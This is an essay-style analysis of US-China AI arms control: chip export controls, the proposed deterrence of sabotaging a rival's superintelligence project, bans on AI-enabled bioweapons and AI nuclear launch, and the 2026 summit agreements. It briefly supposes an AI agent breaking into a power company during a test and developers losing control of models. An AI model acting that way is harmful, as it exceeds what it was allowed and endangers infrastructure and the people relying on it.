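The United States already has a policy meant to keep others behind. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most countries faced a cap, and countries such as China could buy none of the most advanced ones. The Trump administration abandoned the broader rule in May 2025.

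The controls on China remain, although their limits have changed. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the best chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including those for data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

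Chip controls resemble the ban on gas exports that other countries rejected in 1925. The nuclear treaty was unequal too, but it let both superpowers keep the bomb and offered countries without it something in return. Chip controls restrict a great power, China, and offer it nothing. We therefore expect China to object and to build its own chips.

US export controls on AI chips are not a limit that both countries have accepted. Xi Jinping, China's leader, told Trump in September that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China was ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind".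 The controls do not need China's consent, so they may slow it down for years anyway.

A treaty modeled more closely on the nuclear one would let the United States and China keep frontier AI and have them deny it to everyone else. That might suit both of them, but other countries would want something in return, and the obvious offer is access to American and Chinese models. India might doubt such a promise, because its developers lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June. Denying others AI would also be harder than denying them nuclear weapons, because anyone can already download models only months behind the best.

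By contrast, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). But China has little reason to support unequal limits while it is behind in AI, just as it had little reason to support an unequal nuclear treaty before its first nuclear test in 1964.

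### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that rivals could restrain each other without a ban. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They reasoned that a great power would act to stop a rival approaching superintelligence, because it would be in danger whether the rival controlled the system or lost control of it. It could spy on the project, secretly sabotage the training, launch a cyberattack on the data centre's power supply or, ultimately, bomb the data centre. If every government expected this response, they argued, none would try to gain dominance.

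They called this balance Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. To keep it stable, they wanted governments to make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happened inside. They also proposed tracking AI chips much as governments track uranium, to keep the chips from terrorists and hostile smaller states. Their plan thus combines deterrence between the leading powers with a two-tier order that separates those powers from everyone else.

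These threats are meant to stop a rival from getting the technology, unlike the nuclear deterrence their name recalls, which threatens retaliation after an attack. Attacks on nuclear programmes are therefore better precedents. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and Israel and the United States have attacked Iran's nuclear sites. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials considered attacking China's programme but decided against it. No great power has openly bombed another's nuclear forces. Ukraine has destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, but it was already fighting for its survival.

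Secret sabotage is a more believable threat. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges. It slowed the programme but did not end it. Threatening to delay a rival by some months might matter in a close race, but a delay is much less than assured malfunction.

The threat is most credible from a government that fears the technology itself, as the earlier invented figures illustrate. If a rival built superintelligence alone, the state expected to lose 116 when the chance of losing control was 2%, and 260 when it was 20%. If sabotage had an even chance of stopping the rival, it would reduce that expected loss by 58 in the first case and 130 in the second. If it also had a 10% chance of starting a war in which the state would lose 900, it would add an expected loss of 90. The state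 would therefore attack at the higher risk but not at the lower one. A government that fears the technology less might still attack if it considered a rival's victory much worse than these figures assume.

Another weakness is that the balance depends on data centres staying easy to attack. Governments put nuclear missiles in submarines to protect them from a first strike, and they would have the same reason to bury or scatter their data centres. The draft by Scher and colleagues also relies on chips being vulnerable, since gathering them at known sites makes them easier to disable, but each side would have agreed to that arrangement.

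Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly adopted this strategy. If either has prepared to sabotage the other's training runs, it is probably keeping the details secret, which would make the preparations useless as a deterrent.

### Bans on particular uses

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that France had called the meeting, the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. Amodei told the Council he was worried about terrorists misusing AI and about developers losing control of their models.

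States should find this ban easy to accept because they have already accepted most of it. The Biological Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method, including AI. A 2004 Security Council resolution also requires every country to keep such weapons from terrorists, and no government gains from terrorists having them. At the UN in 2025, Trump promised to lead an effort to enforce the convention, using AI to help verify compliance.

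For the same reason, a new promise by itself would add little. The existing convention lacks inspectors, and the Soviet Union cheated on it for two decades. A useful agreement would have to require specific steps from governments, such as testing new models for dangerous biological knowledge or making companies that sell DNA check their orders. Amodei's proposal would also require little change at his own company, since Anthropic says it already tests every model for such abilities. That does not make the proposal a bad idea, but it would restrict Anthropic much less than a ban on superintelligence would.

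Great powers have come closer to agreeing on AI's role in nuclear launch decisions. At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser told reporters afterwards that the president wanted to keep competition with China from turning into conflict (The White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024)).

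Neither side gave up much, because a country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack has time to decide and gains little by leaving the decision to a machine. Even the Soviet Union, which feared that an American strike would kill its leaders, decided in the 1980s against a fully automatic system to retaliate if they were dead. It built one that left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

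The Lima statement was not a treaty and did not include Russia, and nobody can inspect a chain of command to check that a human is in control. It also covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president could keep full control of that decision and still launch because an AI wrongly reported incoming missiles.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given how fast the technology was moving. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations in Geneva were mismatched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Trump and Xi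 agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and formally set it up at their Washington summit in September.

The American text is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, quotes it beside the Chinese government's version. Both texts provide for talks on "risks and benefits", with the next round due by or in November, and for a channel for the governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The American version uses the name "super intelligence", which the White House said both sides had agreed to, but the Chinese version uses "AI". The dialogue covers AI in general under either name, and neither passage limits what either country may build.

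The texts also do not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear how serious an incident would have to be to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still be valuable if, for example, a Chinese AI agent broke into an American power company during a test and Washington needed to find out quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, although the summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

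A modest agenda may help the dialogue last. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* reviews earlier arrangements between the two countries, including regular military talks on safety at sea, and finds that such talks can continue when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some use in them. Such an agenda is unlikely to include chip controls, which Brookings lists among the issues the two governments still have to address.

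Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The public account of what they agreed about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". His wording goes further than the Lima statement because it also covers conventional war.

The arrangement's effect depends heavily on what "major", "launched" and "involved" mean. A general who approved an offensive and then left thousands of drones to choose their own targets for the rest of the day would be involved, and so would a person who had two seconds to approve each target. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement will work. As Bessent described it, the arrangement would not affect intelligence analysis, planning or cyber tools, where armed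 forces currently get most of the benefit from frontier models.

The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and in the same interview Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead. The administration was willing to share a rule about who starts a war but not the means of building better AI, as the utility explanation predicts. But diplomats often begin with easy subjects, so these steps might also be the start of something more ambitious.

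The White House also has a voluntary accord with six AI companies. It may make their models safer, but it is not an agreement between states, so China has no obligations under it. An American company that held back because of the accord would have no assurance that Chinese companies were doing the same.

### Would the country in the lead sign?

One objection to any equal ban is that rivals sign arms agreements only when they are roughly level or when neither can win, so the country that is ahead will put off signing. The Association of the United States Army made much the same argument about Soviet gas in 1986. Some evidence supports the objection. The Baruch Plan failed when only the United States had the bomb, and the superpowers first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had caught up.

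But countries have also signed while they were ahead. The Soviet Union had far more poison gas than the United States when it agreed to deep cuts in 1990. Under the 1987 missile treaty, it destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. In 1922 the United States was building a fleet that could have overtaken Britain's, but it accepted equality instead, partly because Congress did not want to pay for the ships. A lead is worth giving up if it is expensive to keep or if the weapon is no longer very useful.

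The American lead in AI models is also short. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A government with a six-month lead gives up less by stopping than one with a ten-year lead, and it has reason to bargain before the lead disappears. But the American lead in chips seems longer, and Washington may hope this lead will eventually widen the one in models.

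China might be the one to refuse, because the draft would let countries keep the models and chips they already had, leaving the United States with better models and more computing power to run them. The Soviet Union had a similar objection to the Baruch Plan. China might not accept staying behind the United States for decades, even with an equal veto.

The objection is weakest if nobody can control superintelligence, because then neither side can win. A government that thinks the risk of losing control is high does not want to build first, so being ahead gives it no reason to delay accepting limits. The objection is right about a government that thinks the risk is low, because that government does want to build first. The leading government's beliefs about control therefore matter most, and a serious accident may do more to change them than a narrow lead over China would.

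### Banning a weapon before anyone knows its value

Banning a weapon in advance is also difficult, because governments do not yet know what they would be giving up. If the weapon later proves useful, they may break the ban, as happened with gas. In 1899 several European powers, including Germany and France, promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In 1915 Germany tried to break the stalemate in the trenches by releasing chlorine from cylinders, which were not shells. Both sides were soon firing gas shells as well.

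The ban on blinding lasers has done better. Governments adopted it in 1995, before anyone had used such weapons widely in war, but China was already advertising one for export. The US Army was close to producing a laser that soldiers could mount on a rifle, which the Pentagon cancelled that October.

The ban covers very little. Its first article, which Scher and colleagues quote, forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to permanently blind people who are looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses. It also forbids states to transfer such lasers to anyone, but not to develop or own them. Armies may still use other lasers to find targets, guide bombs and damage equipment. States could therefore accept the ban without knowing how useful lasers would become, because it left most of that future value untouched.

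The same was true of the 1967 treaty that forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. The superpowers could easily give those up because missiles on the ground and in submarines worked better. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites from orbit, which Russia denied. If the accusation is true, Russia lost interest in the ban when it found a new use for the weapon.

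A ban on AI control of nuclear launch could be as narrow as the ban on blinding lasers. It would cover one decision and leave armies free to use AI for almost everything else, so governments would not have to guess how good AI will become. A ban on weapons that choose human targets would be harder to agree on, because soldiers in Ukraine have already found that drones work better when they can finish an attack without a radio link.

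The laser ban is a poor model for superintelligence. As Scher and colleagues note, its wording would not stop a country from testing such a system or making one by accident, and with superintelligence a single accident might be catastrophic. The ban they propose has to begin well before the dangerous point, so it covers a range of models that nobody has built yet and that might be safe and very useful. Their draft would therefore require governments to give up most of the next generation of AI, whereas the laser ban let them keep lasers that weren't designed to blind.
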